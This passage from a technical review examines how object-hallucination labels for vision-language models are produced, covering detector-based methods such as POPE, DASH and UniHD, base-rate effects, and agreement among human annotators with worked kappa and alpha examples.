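Suppose the top scores average 0.5. If three of the four boxes overlap closely, the three numbers might be 0.75, 0.8 and 0.7, which gives S_spa = 0.42 and S = 0.46. If the four boxes are scattered across the image, the method sets the first two numbers to 0.25, and S falls to 0.15.

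Ren and colleagues tested this on 1,531 object mentions from LLaVA-1.5's captions, of which 373 were hallucinated according to the COCO-based reference. The AUROC was 0.85, which is useful for ranking mentions but leaves many errors at any threshold. In its calibrated setting, the method rejected 464 mentions, so at least 91 of them must have been of objects in the reference. Some of the apparent errors may be COCO's, because an object that OWL-ViT correctly finds but the annotators overlooked is scored as a mistake by OWL-ViT.

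The method also works poorly on small or partly hidden objects, and on images with several objects of the same kind. In a room with six similar chairs, the detector may box a different chair for each of the four phrasings. All four boxes would be correct, but the score would drop because they do not overlap.

On POPE, Ren and colleagues used the scores to adjust LLaVA-1.5's yes/no answers. On one adversarial set, a moderate adjustment corrected 240 wrong answers but made 109 right answers wrong. A stronger adjustment cut recall from 84.9% to 72.1%, because the model answered "no" about more objects that were present. On the easier random questions, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.5%, because the model already answered most of them correctly and there were fewer errors to fix.

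### POPE without human annotations

POPE only needs a list of the objects in each image, which a segmentation model can supply. Li and colleagues used SEEM to build versions of POPE for COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA images. On COCO, they could compare the results with those from human annotations.

| F1 on COCO images | Human annotations | SEEM |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, random | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 78.5% | 72.0% |
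| MiniGPT-4, random | 78.9% | 71.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, adversarial | 71.4% | 62.7% |
| LLaVA, random | 68.7% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA, adversarial | 67.0% | 66.4% |

The three models mostly kept the same order, which Li and colleagues took as a sign of reliability. But on the adversarial questions, MiniGPT-4 lost almost nine points of F1 and fell from second place to last. LLaVA's F1 stayed near 66.7% with either answer key because it said "yes" to almost everything. Today's leading models often differ by a point or less on POPE, so a much smaller change in scores can reorder them.

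Li and colleagues thought the scores were lower because SEEM's finer-grained output made the questions harder. The scores may also be lower because SEEM missed objects. Based on the published figures, InstructBLIP answered "yes" to about 45% of the adversarial questions labeled "no" when the labels came from human annotations, and about 71% when they came from SEEM. If SEEM did miss objects, some of those extra "yes" answers were correct, but we can't tell how many from the scores alone. Li and colleagues do warn that a tool's categories may not match those of human annotators.

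This also affects more recent results. Ren and colleagues average their POPE scores over COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, so SEEM probably produced the answer key for two thirds of each average.

### DASH

DASH (Detection and Assessment of Systematic Hallucinations) uses an object detector to search the web for images that make a model hallucinate. Augustin and colleagues designed it to run without human labels. For each of 380 objects, it works as follows:

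1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that suggest the object but do not contain it. For a fire engine, one might be a fire station with red doors.
2. One version of DASH searches with these descriptions directly. The other uses an image generator to turn each one into a picture that minimises −log p(yes) − log(1 − p(object)). Here p(yes) is the vision-language model's probability of saying that it sees the object, and p(object) is OWLv2's score. The result is a picture that fools the first model without showing the object to the second.
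3. Each description or picture retrieves 20 similar real images from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. DASH keeps an image only if the vision-language model says "yes" and OWLv2's score is no higher than 0.1.
4. Each remaining image retrieves up to 50 more, which go through the same two filters. DASH then groups similar images into clusters.

Across three vision-language models, this produced about 950,000 images labelled as causing hallucinations.

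DASH deliberately uses a low threshold of 0.1, so even weak evidence of the object is enough to discard an image. This keeps false hallucination labels rare, but it also discards some real hallucinations. That is acceptable for a collection of examples, but it would bias an estimate of how often a model hallucinates.

To check OWLv2's labels, Augustin and colleagues examined ten images per object from one of the runs. The object was in fact present in 5.2% of the images, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. They also checked 137 POPE questions on which the same model, PaliGemma, had supposedly hallucinated. The object was present in 25.5% of these cases, and 22.6% were ambiguous. By this measure, OWLv2's labels were considerably more accurate than the human COCO annotations that POPE relies on.

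Most of OWLv2's errors came from a few kinds of object. It missed mountain bikes that were very small in the picture, but also pots and taps in plain view. It did not recognise plush or cartoon mice, or coloured eggs. It did not label vans and trucks as cars, which is arguably a difference in definition.

DASH also found more hallucinations for rare objects than for common ones, and Augustin and colleagues concluded that vision-language models are more prone to hallucinating rare objects. That is plausible, but if OWLv2 is also worse at recognising rare objects, some of the difference comes from the labels.

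When Augustin and colleagues reversed the task and looked for objects that a model had missed, OWLv2 performed worse, and they recommend replacing it for larger experiments of that kind. A detector's accuracy in checking for hallucinated objects is therefore little evidence of its accuracy in finding missed ones.

### Why the base rate matters

The 5.2% in the DASH check is the share of hallucination labels that were clearly false, not the share of present objects that OWLv2 missed. DASH deliberately retrieves images that are unlikely to contain the object, so there are few present objects to miss. In captions, most of the objects a model mentions are present, so there are many more to miss.

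Imagine 1,000 object mentions, of which 100 are hallucinated. An object detector misses 10% of present objects and wrongly finds 5% of absent ones. It misses 90 of the 900 present objects, which produces 90 false hallucination labels. It correctly reports 95 of the 100 hallucinated objects as absent. The share of its hallucination labels that are false is

90 ÷ (90 + 95) = 49%

The measured hallucination rate is 18.5% instead of 10%. The same object detector does much better or worse depending on how often the model hallucinates:

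| True hallucination rate | False hallucination labels | Correct hallucination labels | Share false | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 285 | 20% | 35.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 95 | 49% | 18.5% |
| 2% | 98 | 19 | 84% | 11.7% |

As models improve, hallucination labels from the same object detector become less trustworthy. The labels also understate the differences between models. If a detector flags 95% of hallucinated objects but also 10% of real ones, a model that hallucinates 2% of its objects has a measured rate of 11.7%, and a model that hallucinates 10% has a measured rate of 18.5%. The true rates differ by a factor of five, but the measured rates differ by a factor of about 1.6.

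A lower detection threshold can help. Suppose it reduces the share of present objects that the detector misses to 2%, but raises the share of absent objects that it wrongly finds to 25%. If 100 of 1,000 mentioned objects were hallucinated, there would be 18 false hallucination labels and 75 correct ones, so only 19% of the labels would be false. The measured hallucination rate would be 9.3%, close to the true 10%, but a quarter of the hallucinations would go unrecorded.

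### Using two object detectors

Peng and colleagues search for each object with both Grounding DINO and YOLO World. They label an object as hallucinated if neither detector finds it, factual if both do, and uncertain if only one does. They ignore uncertain objects.

In the example above, suppose two object detectors have the same error rates and err independently. They would agree that an object is absent for only 9 of the 900 present objects and about 90 of the 100 hallucinated ones. The share of false hallucination labels would fall from 49% to about 9%, but about 17% of mentions would have no label because the detectors disagree. Real detectors do not err independently, since a tiny or half-hidden object is hard for both, so the actual gain would be smaller.

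Peng and colleagues used the labels to train LLaVA-1.5 to hallucinate less, and compared the share of its responses that still contained hallucinations. They did not measure the accuracy of the labels directly.

| Labels used in training | Responses with hallucinations |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.7% |
| OmDet | 19.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3% |
| YOLO World | 12.3% |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO World | 6.6% |

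OmDet, another open-vocabulary object detector, often detected objects that were not there. In a separate comparison, ignoring uncertain objects in training left hallucinations in 4.3% of responses, compared with 8.3% when they were treated as hallucinated and 10.3% when they were treated as factual. This suggests that the doubtful labels did more harm than good. In an evaluation, though, leaving out uncertain objects can make the results look too good, because small and hidden objects are probably also where models make the most mistakes.

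### Adding other tools

Object detectors cannot check everything a model writes. *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes UniHD, a system that combines a detector with other tools. A vision-language model, either GPT-4V or Gemini, splits the text into claims and writes questions for the tools. Grounding DINO looks for objects, a text-recognition model reads any lettering and a web search checks facts. The vision-language model itself answers questions about colours, positions and actions, then uses the image and all the evidence to label each claim.

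On claims that people had labelled, UniHD with GPT-4V was 81.9% accurate, compared with 79.3% for GPT-4V with two worked examples and no tools. The gain was mainly on claims about facts and text in images. Accuracy on attributes hardly improved because UniHD had no separate tool for them. Sometimes a tool returned false evidence and GPT-4V followed it, and sometimes GPT-4V kept its first answer despite correct evidence. *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on checking claims, including claims about attributes and relations, and found accuracies from 67% to 85%.

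The share of UniHD's hallucination labels that are correct depends heavily on how common hallucinations are in the test. UniHD missed 14.7% of the hallucinated claims and wrongly flagged 22.3% of the supported ones. About 55% of the claims in the test were hallucinated, so most of its hallucination labels were correct. If only 10% of the claims had been hallucinated and the error rates had stayed the same, about 70% of its hallucination labels would have been false.

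Later systems use different evidence. According to the 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues, one compares structured descriptions of the image and the text, and outperforms earlier methods on the same benchmark. The survey lists dependence on external models and limited efficiency as weaknesses of the approach.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose a photo of a kitchen shows a toaster oven, and both the vision-language model and the object detector mistake it for a microwave. The caption's mention of a microwave counts as supported because the detector also reported one, and the results don't reveal the error.

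This makes an object detector's average error rate misleading. A detector might wrongly find 5% of absent objects overall, but the absent objects in captions are ones that another vision model has already wrongly reported. If the detector wrongly finds 30% of those, it will miss 30 of the 100 hallucinations in the earlier example instead of 5.

Errors that a model shares with the object detector can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each hallucinate 10% of the objects they mention, and the detector misses 10% of the real objects each one mentions. If the detector also falsely detects 30% of the first model's hallucinated objects and 5% of the second's, their measured hallucination rates will be 16% and 18.5%. The first model looks better only because the detector shares more of its errors.

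Such overlap is more likely when the detector and the evaluated model have similar components. Many vision-language models process images with a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and OWL-ViT also builds on CLIP. Augustin and colleagues compared two vision-language models that differed only in the component that processes images. The model with CLIP hallucinated on an average of 60% of the DASH images, and the model with SigLIP, an alternative to CLIP, on 43%. The image component therefore has a large effect on which pictures cause a model to hallucinate.

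DASH keeps an image only when the vision-language model and OWLv2 disagree, so it cannot find errors that the two share. Augustin and colleagues say that their cautious threshold of 0.1 could be a limitation with the most advanced models. If those models' remaining mistakes mostly involve objects that look like something else, OWLv2 may often score above 0.1 on the same images, and DASH would discard them.

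## Human annotators and how often they agree

A person looking at a photograph can check colours, counts, lettering and positions as well as objects. Researchers therefore usually judge every other labeller against human labels. But two people given the same picture, text and instructions often label the text differently.

### From guidelines to a label

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2023) describes M-HalDetect, an early large annotation project. A model wrote four descriptions of each of 4,000 COCO images. Ten annotators took a training course and had to get at least 85% of the example tasks right. They marked stretches of each description as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", which covers subjective remarks such as praise for the vibrancy of urban life. They could choose "unsure" as a last resort.

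Two minor rules in this protocol can make labels wrong. Annotators are allowed to skip a few words in a crowded sentence, and unmarked words count as accurate, so any hallucination in the skipped words is missed. When Gunjal and colleagues convert the marks into sentence labels, they count "unsure" as inaccurate, which produces a false hallucination label whenever the doubtful passage was supported.

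For *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) used a much larger and less selected group. On a public crowdsourcing platform, 211 annotators checked 6,854 descriptions from twelve models, clicking on each wrong word and choosing one of six error types. A pilot with 200 descriptions, reported in the supplement, turned up so many wrong numbers that the researchers gave them their own category. They also discarded responses from annotators who behaved suspiciously. Neither project reports an agreement coefficient, so it is unclear how often a second annotator would have marked the same words.

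Measuring agreement requires at least two people to label the same item independently. For the test set they used with UniHD, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT split each text into claims, which three annotators with graduate-level qualifications then labelled. The annotators settled uncertain cases by majority vote.

In *Halluverse-M3*, a text-only study, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators discuss each disagreement until they agreed on one label. This produces a clean dataset but hides the disagreement unless the researchers measure it first. Mickus and colleagues instead publish every annotator's marks, along with the share of annotators who marked each character.

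Some recent projects ask people only about disputed cases. In *HalluWord* (2026), two models labeled every response word by word. They chose identical words in 83% of responses, and people reviewed the disputed content in the rest. This saves a lot of work, but nobody checks for errors that both models make, except in an additional audit of 300 responses.

### Agreement coefficients

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items that two annotators label the same way. Its weakness is that people who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

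κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two annotators label 100 sentences. They agree on 90, marking 45 as hallucinated and 45 as supported, and disagree on the other 10, with each marking 5 of those as hallucinated. Each annotator uses each label half the time, so Pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

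Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to three or more annotators. The observed agreement for an item is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on it. If three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item scores ⅓. Pₒ is the average over all items, and Pₑ is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the whole dataset.

Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

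α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha allows for missing labels and different numbers of annotators per item, and it can count some disagreements as worse than others. For unordered categories in a large dataset, alpha nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

All three coefficients estimate chance from how often annotators actually used each label. The free-marginal form of alpha assumes instead that every label is equally likely. With two labels, chance disagreement is always one half, so

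α_free = 1 − 2Dₒ

Researchers often describe agreement scores from 0.6 to 0.8 as "substantial" and higher ones as "almost perfect". These terms don't account for how common hallucinations are in the data, which can affect the score more than how carefully the annotators worked.

### Why rare hallucinations distort kappa

Suppose the two annotators again agree on 90 of 100 sentences, but this time they both mark all 90 as supported. They split evenly on the other 10 as before. Each annotator has marked 95 sentences as supported, so

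Pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

κ = (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

Two annotators who agree on 90% of claims have a kappa of 0.8 if each marks half the claims as supported, but a kappa slightly below zero if each marks 95% as supported. In the second case, they would agree on 90.5% of claims by chance.

Kappa also falls when the annotators' error rates stay the same. Imagine two annotators who each mislabel 5% of hallucinated sentences and 5% of supported ones, independently of each other:

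| Sentences that are hallucinated | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Free-marginal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 2% | 90.5% | 0.25 | 0.81 |

Going by the usual names, their agreement is "almost perfect" on a poor model's output and weak on a good model's output.

In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a text-only benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, two native speakers labelled each model's outputs as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0% of Qwen3-235B's outputs and 91.5% of GPT-4.1's, but kappa was 0.58 for Qwen3 and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 86% for Qwen3 and 47% for GPT-4.1, so the annotators must have given most of Qwen3's outputs the same label. The researchers conclude from the percentages that blatant fabrications are easier to agree on than the subtler errors of stronger models.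 That may be true, but as measured by kappa, agreement was higher for GPT-4.1 than for Qwen3.

Kappa is still useful despite this. In the example with a kappa of −0.05, the annotators marked ten sentences as hallucinated between them and agreed on none. Free-marginal alpha is 0.80 there, which suggests reliable labels even though the hallucination labels are not reliable at all. It also helps to report the F1 of one annotator's hallucination labels measured against the other's, which is 0 in this example and 0.90 in the one with equal numbers of each label.

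Another check is to report two coefficients that treat chance differently. *CrossHallu* (2026), a text-only study that compared a judge with a human annotator, reports both kappa and AC1, which is less affected than kappa when one label dominates. Both were 0.82, so the high agreement was not due to label frequencies.

### SHEEP

In August 2026, Mickus and colleagues released the most detailed data on how often human annotators agree about images. Their dataset, SHEEP (a Set for Human-written and Electronic Erroneous Productions), contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, divided equally among Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three people labelled each answer.

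The questions come from two collections designed to be difficult. HaloQuest has confusing pictures and questions with false premises, and VISaGE has unusual objects such as three-legged cats. The answers come from three sources:

- **Random:** 9,200 answers drawn at random from the outputs of five vision-language models.
- **Judge-selected:** 9,200 answers from the same models, chosen with the help of a judge to include more of the rarer kinds of error.
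- **Human-written:** 1,600 answers in which people deliberately included a mistake. The writers wrote 100 answers in each language, and the team translated each into the other three and corrected the translations.

The writers imitated the style of a language model but could not use one. Each answer had to contain one kind of mistake, visible in the picture without a web search.

Mickus and colleagues recruited twelve annotators per language, mostly university students in Europe, though one of the French annotators dropped out. They practised on throwaway examples, attended a briefing and could ask questions throughout. Each labelled about 1,250 answers over a month, for around €15 an hour. They highlighted the words that were wrong and gave each highlight one of five labels: invention, mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting or other. The guidelines also covered statements that the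 picture cannot confirm.

The researchers measured three kinds of agreement, including agreement on whether an answer contains any hallucination and agreement on the type of error. They used free-marginal alpha for the first, because the three sources were meant to have different hallucination rates, and ordinary alpha for the second.

| Source of answers | Any hallucination | Type of error, all answers | Type of error, if all annotators saw a hallucination |
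|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Judge-selected | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Human-written | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 |

(One appendix table in the paper has its column headings in a different order from the others. The figures here follow the order that makes the tables consistent.)

An alpha of 0.41 means that a pair of annotators agreed about 70% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination, compared with 50% if they had flipped coins. With three annotators and two possible labels, all three agreed on only about 56% of the answers, and the majority vote overruled one annotator on the other 44%.

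Agreement was higher on the human-written answers, but all three annotators still agreed on only about 68% of them, even though the writers had put a mistake into every one. On the rest, at least one annotator missed the mistake or did not consider it one, or translation had removed it.

When classifying errors, annotators mainly confused invention with mischaracterization. If a caption calls a kettle a teapot, one annotator may say it describes the kettle wrongly and another that it invents a teapot. When an annotator had marked several errors, Mickus and colleagues compared only the first. Using the longest instead lowered the values in the last column of the table to 0.37, 0.45 and 0.59.

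### Agreement on the exact words

The third measure is the overlap between highlighted passages, calculated as the number of characters both annotators highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. Suppose one annotator highlights "blue" in the kitchen caption and another highlights "blue kettle". They have found the same error, but the overlap is only 4 ÷ 11 = 0.36.

Annotators can differ widely in how much text they highlight, as an example from SHEEP shows. A model was asked in French what the black sheep in a picture was doing, and it replied in two sentences that the sheep was grazing with its head down. All three annotators said that the answer contained an invention. One highlighted four short phrases, another two longer passages, and the third the entire answer, although the guidelines asked for the fewest characters that would need to change. The overlap between pairs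 of annotators' highlights averaged about 0.59, even though they agreed on everything else.

Across all the judge-selected answers, the average overlap was 0.42, or 0.31 if the annotators also had to choose the same type of error. The next table gives the figures by model and by language, with the random and judge-selected answers combined.

| | Any hallucination | Overlap | Overlap with the same type of error |
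|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| English | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Italian | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| French | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Agreement varies more between models than between the three sources of answers. The labels for Qwen3-VL are considerably less certain than those for Gemma 3, even though the same people labelled both. Differences between languages are harder to interpret because each language had its own annotators. French agreement may be low because of something about the French answers, or because the eleven French annotators happened to read the guidelines differently. English annotators agreed fairly well on whether there was an error but had the lowest agreement on which words contained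 it, so agreement on one task is a poor guide to agreement on the other.

Mickus and colleagues argue that human-written answers can replace model outputs when testing hallucination detectors, partly because annotators agree more on them. Annotators did agree more, but partly because Mickus and colleagues had asked for mistakes that anyone could find in the picture. The higher agreement does not show that labels on ordinary model outputs are equally reliable.

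### Why other studies report higher agreement

Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 for their three annotators, whose raw agreement was also higher than in SHEEP. About half of the claims they labeled were hallucinated, so the kappa corresponds to roughly 91% agreement, compared with about 70% for SHEEP's random answers.

Other studies report similar or higher figures. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), two or three reviewers per item looked at an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. In the text-only *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked answers against verified reference answers and supporting evidence. Abdaljalil and colleagues showed annotators a text next to a version in which a language model had inserted one error, and asked whether the altered version contained a hallucination and, if so, which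 type.

| Study | What the annotators decided | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mickus and colleagues, random answers | Whether an answer contains any hallucination | 0.41 |
| Abdaljalil and colleagues (text-only) | Which type of error the edited version contains, if any | 0.74–0.83 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether one claim is hallucinated | 0.82 |
| *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* | Whether a proposed answer is correct | 0.86 |
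| *Halluscoring 2026* (text-only) | Whether an answer is hallucinated, given a verified reference | 0.94–0.98 |

These studies differ in several ways at once, and none isolates a single factor. Still, some explanations fit better than others.

Annotators' expertise explains little of the variation in how often they agree. Chen and colleagues used annotators with graduate-level qualifications, but Park and colleagues had ordinary crowd workers check samples from HalLoc and report that the workers agreed on every one. In SHEEP, agreement among the same people was 0.41 on one set of answers and 0.57 on another, so their qualifications cannot explain the difference.

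The same comparison shows that the choice of items affects agreement. Chen and colleagues took their image descriptions from early models, which made many obvious errors, and Park and colleagues checked hallucinations they had inserted themselves. But selection is probably not the whole explanation, since SHEEP's human-written answers also contained deliberate errors and agreement on them was still well below 0.8.

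Short answers help annotators agree, but not in every case. A long description contains more doubtful claims to disagree about, but it may also contain an obvious error that settles whether the description has a hallucination. Two people who disagree about whether the kitchen caption can say "early morning" will still agree that it contains a hallucination, because of the microwave. Length reduces agreement mainly when the only possible errors are doubtful ones, which becomes more common as models improve.

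The most convincing explanation is that the annotators had a narrower question. SHEEP's annotators had to find the errors in texts of up to several paragraphs and decide where each error began and ended. Park and colleagues' workers only had to say whether words already marked as hallucinated were false. The words were false in 91% of the samples, so even deliberately inserted hallucinations are sometimes true. *Halluscoring 2026* narrows the question further by supplying the correct answer, so annotators mostly compare two texts.

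The results of Abdaljalil and colleagues fit this explanation. Their annotators could see exactly what had changed, but had to choose between three types of error and give ungrammatical edits a separate label. Agreement was lowest, at 0.74, in Hindi, where the editing had introduced many grammatical mistakes. *HalluVerse25* (2025), an earlier text-only dataset with a similar design, reports kappas of 0.72 to 0.81 for annotators who had 45 minutes of training. Seeing the original text does not produce near-perfect agreement if the labels are hard to tell apart.

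Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, generated images in which the requested detail is missing, such as a clock without hands or a badge with illegible lettering, so any definite time or name counts as a hallucination. This removes most doubt about the image, provided that the image generator really did leave the detail out, but the model's reply can still be hard to label. One model replied that a name on a badge was not clearly readable, but that it seemed to start with "Nat". This reply combines an expression of uncertainty, which the rules accept, with an invented detail, which they reject.

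High agreement coefficients also need checking. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, reviewers of the hardest set of questions agreed 98.3% of the time, with an alpha of 0.86. These figures imply that they marked only about 6% of the answers as incorrect, yet the paper reports that reviewers changed 43% of the answers in that set. They may have rewritten many answers they had marked as correct, in which case the coefficient measures agreement on something narrower than whether an answer needed changing. The reviewers also saw the model's proposed answer from the start, which may have influenced all of them in the same direction. The annotator in *CrossHallu* did not see the judge's labels while working, to avoid a similar influence.

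### Slips, lack of expertise and different readings

Annotators disagree for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Some disagreements come from slips. An annotator who has already checked hundreds of answers may overlook a wrong number in the middle of a paragraph. In ZINA's dataset, the average description is 174 words long, and the annotator has to compare all of it with the picture. Slips are fairly random, so a majority vote among several people removes most of them. However, several people may miss the same error if it is hard to see, such as one involving a small object in the background.

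Some labeling errors come from a lack of expertise. Someone without medical training cannot tell whether an X-ray supports the word "fracture", and someone who does not know a city cannot tell whether a caption names the right street. Adding annotators with the same gap in knowledge does not help. They may agree perfectly and all be wrong, which no agreement coefficient can detect. Researchers can address this by recruiting people who know the subject or giving annotators a reliable reference, as *Halluscoring 2026* does.

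The third reason is that careful, competent people understand the guidelines differently. The instructions in *ZINA* define six kinds of error, with an example of each, but do not specify whether to mark an unsupported claim such as "It is early morning" in the kitchen caption. One annotator might mark it and another might not, and both would have followed the instructions. A majority vote would then record the more common reading among the people who labeled that caption, and a different group could produce the opposite label.

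Researchers can tell these cases apart by showing annotators their conflicting labels. Someone who overlooked the microwave will usually correct the label at once, and someone who lacked a fact will change the label after learning it. Someone who read the instructions differently will defend the original label, and the researchers then have to clarify the rule or accept that the item has more than one reasonable label.

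## Scenes and statements on which people disagree

People sometimes disagree about a label even when they work carefully and follow the same instructions. An item can be ambiguous because people can't see it clearly, because a word has no sharp boundary, or because people differ on how much they are allowed to infer. A larger image may show whether there is a fork on a distant table, but it won't help people decide whether the table counts as a dining table.

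### Objects that are hard to see

Perceptual ambiguity arises when an object is tiny, blurred or half hidden. The object was either in the scene or not, but people cannot tell which from the image.

People's answers to questions about an image depend on how they view it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people answer questions online about images from ten benchmarks, with two possible answers to each question. When participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 66.9% right, and everyone gave the same answer on 21.6% of the items. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right and all agreed on 44.8% of the items.

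Extra time helped less with very small objects. One of the ten benchmarks, V*, tests fine details in large images, but participants saw every image at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and could not zoom in. Even in the best condition, they got 60.6% of the V* questions right, when guessing would give 50%. The published human score is 98.95%, but that is for the full benchmark with its original answer options. On one V* question, 13 of 14 text-generating models chose the correct answer, but no more than two of five people did in any condition. Labels based on those people's votes would have marked the models' correct answers as hallucinations.

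Kang and colleagues recommend either letting people zoom in or stating that the display limited their score. Only one of the 101 benchmark reports they checked gave the screen resolution.

### Words without sharp boundaries

POPE-R, the revision of POPE in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*, excludes a photograph of a table with a bag on it and no food. POPE asks whether the photograph shows a dining table, and people could disagree about whether this table is one. POPE-R also excludes a photograph of a cat lying on something that may or may not be a bed. Neuhaus and Hein had the same problem with a motorcycle, which is a bicycle only if "bicycle" includes motorised ones.

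A definition can settle such disagreements about categories. If any table with chairs around it counts as a dining table, the bag doesn't affect the label. But another sensible definition would produce different labels, and researchers also have to decide which labels are ambiguous and which are wrong. POPE-R treats a computer monitor labelled as a TV as an annotation error, although many people watch television on a monitor.

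### Statements that go beyond what is visible

Inferential ambiguity occurs when people agree about everything visible in an image and about what a word means, but disagree about whether the image supports the word. For example, they may disagree about whether a photograph of a man next to a whiteboard supports a caption that calls him a teacher.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the image resolves such disagreements. Five people judged each of 225 sentences twice, first against a caption and later against the photograph it described. They decided whether the sentence followed from the evidence, contradicted it or did neither, which corresponds to supported, contradicted and unsupported content. The photograph reduced disagreement on 63 sentences and increased it on 85, with no clear change on average. A photograph can supply a fact missing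 from the caption, but it also gives people more details to interpret. Riedler and colleagues chose sentences that the captions had originally left undecided, so disagreement may be rarer in ordinary data.

People also rated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. With photographs, average confidence was 5.4 when all five people agreed and 4.8 when they split three to two. Many people in a split vote are therefore fairly sure of their answers, so asking annotators to flag doubtful items will miss some disputed ones.

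VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with ten human answers each, gives a rough idea of how often people disagree. According to *DLWM* (2026), fewer than seven of the ten people gave the most common answer on 18.6% of the validation questions. Some of those disagreements reflect subjective questions or different wordings of the same answer.

### Rulings on inferences and hedges

In the guidelines for SHEEP, Mickus and colleagues tell annotators to mark facts that the image cannot confirm but to accept plausible inferences from what is visible. Annotators should mark "teacher" as a description of a man unless the image makes his occupation very clear, for instance by showing him in front of a class of students. They should mark "Mexican" in "This restaurant serves Mexican food" if nothing in the picture suggests Mexican food, but accept "a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in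 the background. They should even accept that a man is sad because he lost his job, if the image shows his expression, a termination notice and the office belongings he is packing into a box.

These rulings don't settle how strong the evidence must be. Rows of empty desks are weaker evidence than a class of students, and each annotator has to decide whether the desks are enough.

Mickus and colleagues have annotators ignore hedges and judge the underlying claim, so "The man might be a teacher" gets the same label as "The man is a teacher". Elsewhere in the paper, they say that annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty, because uncertainty is desirable. Someone who read only that version might leave the whole hedged claim unmarked.

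Other projects use different criteria. Hong and colleagues accept appropriate expressions of uncertainty. *Hal-Eval* (2024) is more lenient about inference, since its prompt for creating hallucinated objects defines hallucination as information neither explicitly present in the image nor implied by it. The next table applies SHEEP's guidelines and simplified versions of these two alternatives.

| Statement and image | SHEEP's guidelines | Accept anything implied | Accept anything hedged |
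|---|---|---|---|
| "This is a street in Paris", Eiffel Tower in view | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| "The man is a teacher", whiteboard but no students | Hallucinated | Arguably supported | Hallucinated |
| "The man might be a teacher", same image | Hallucinated | Arguably supported | Supported |
| "It looks like a blue kettle", red kettle in view | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Supported |

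The rule for hedged claims can change a model's hallucination rate even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 claims are unsupported, and a new version puts "it looks like" in front of 6 of them. If hedged claims are acceptable, the rate falls from 10% to 4%. Under SHEEP's guidelines, it stays at 10%, but the model gets no credit for warning the reader.

### Four ways to treat ambiguous items

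Suppose three annotators label 100 sentences. All three mark 10 sentences as hallucinated, two mark another 10, one marks another 20, and nobody marks the remaining 60. The hallucination rate depends on how the 30 disputed sentences are counted.

| Treatment | The 30 disputed sentences | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 10 count as hallucinated, 20 as supported | 20% |
| "Ambiguous" label | They form a separate group | 10%, with 30% ambiguous |
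| Dropping | They leave the test | 10 ÷ 70 = 14.3% |
| Soft labels | Each counts as ⅓ or ⅔ of a hallucination | 23.3% |

A majority vote gives every item one label, works with all the usual metrics and removes most isolated mistakes. But it makes a two-to-one vote look the same as a unanimous one, and a small panel can easily choose the less common view. If 60% of suitable annotators would mark a sentence as hallucinated, about 35% of random three-person panels would label it as not hallucinated.

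An "ambiguous" label keeps doubtful items visible, but it can combine different kinds of doubt. Saito and colleagues use "unknown" both for objects too small to recognise and for things an image cannot show, such as smell or wind. A description of a small object may well be correct, but a description of a smell is unsupported, and SHEEP's annotators would mark it as a hallucination. The label also depends on someone noticing the ambiguity. Neuhaus and Hein relied on two people, who may have shared a reading that others would dispute.

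POPE-R drops the ambiguous items, and so does RePOPE, which removes about 9% of POPE's questions. This leaves a cleaner answer key, so a model no longer loses points for choosing the less popular of two reasonable answers.

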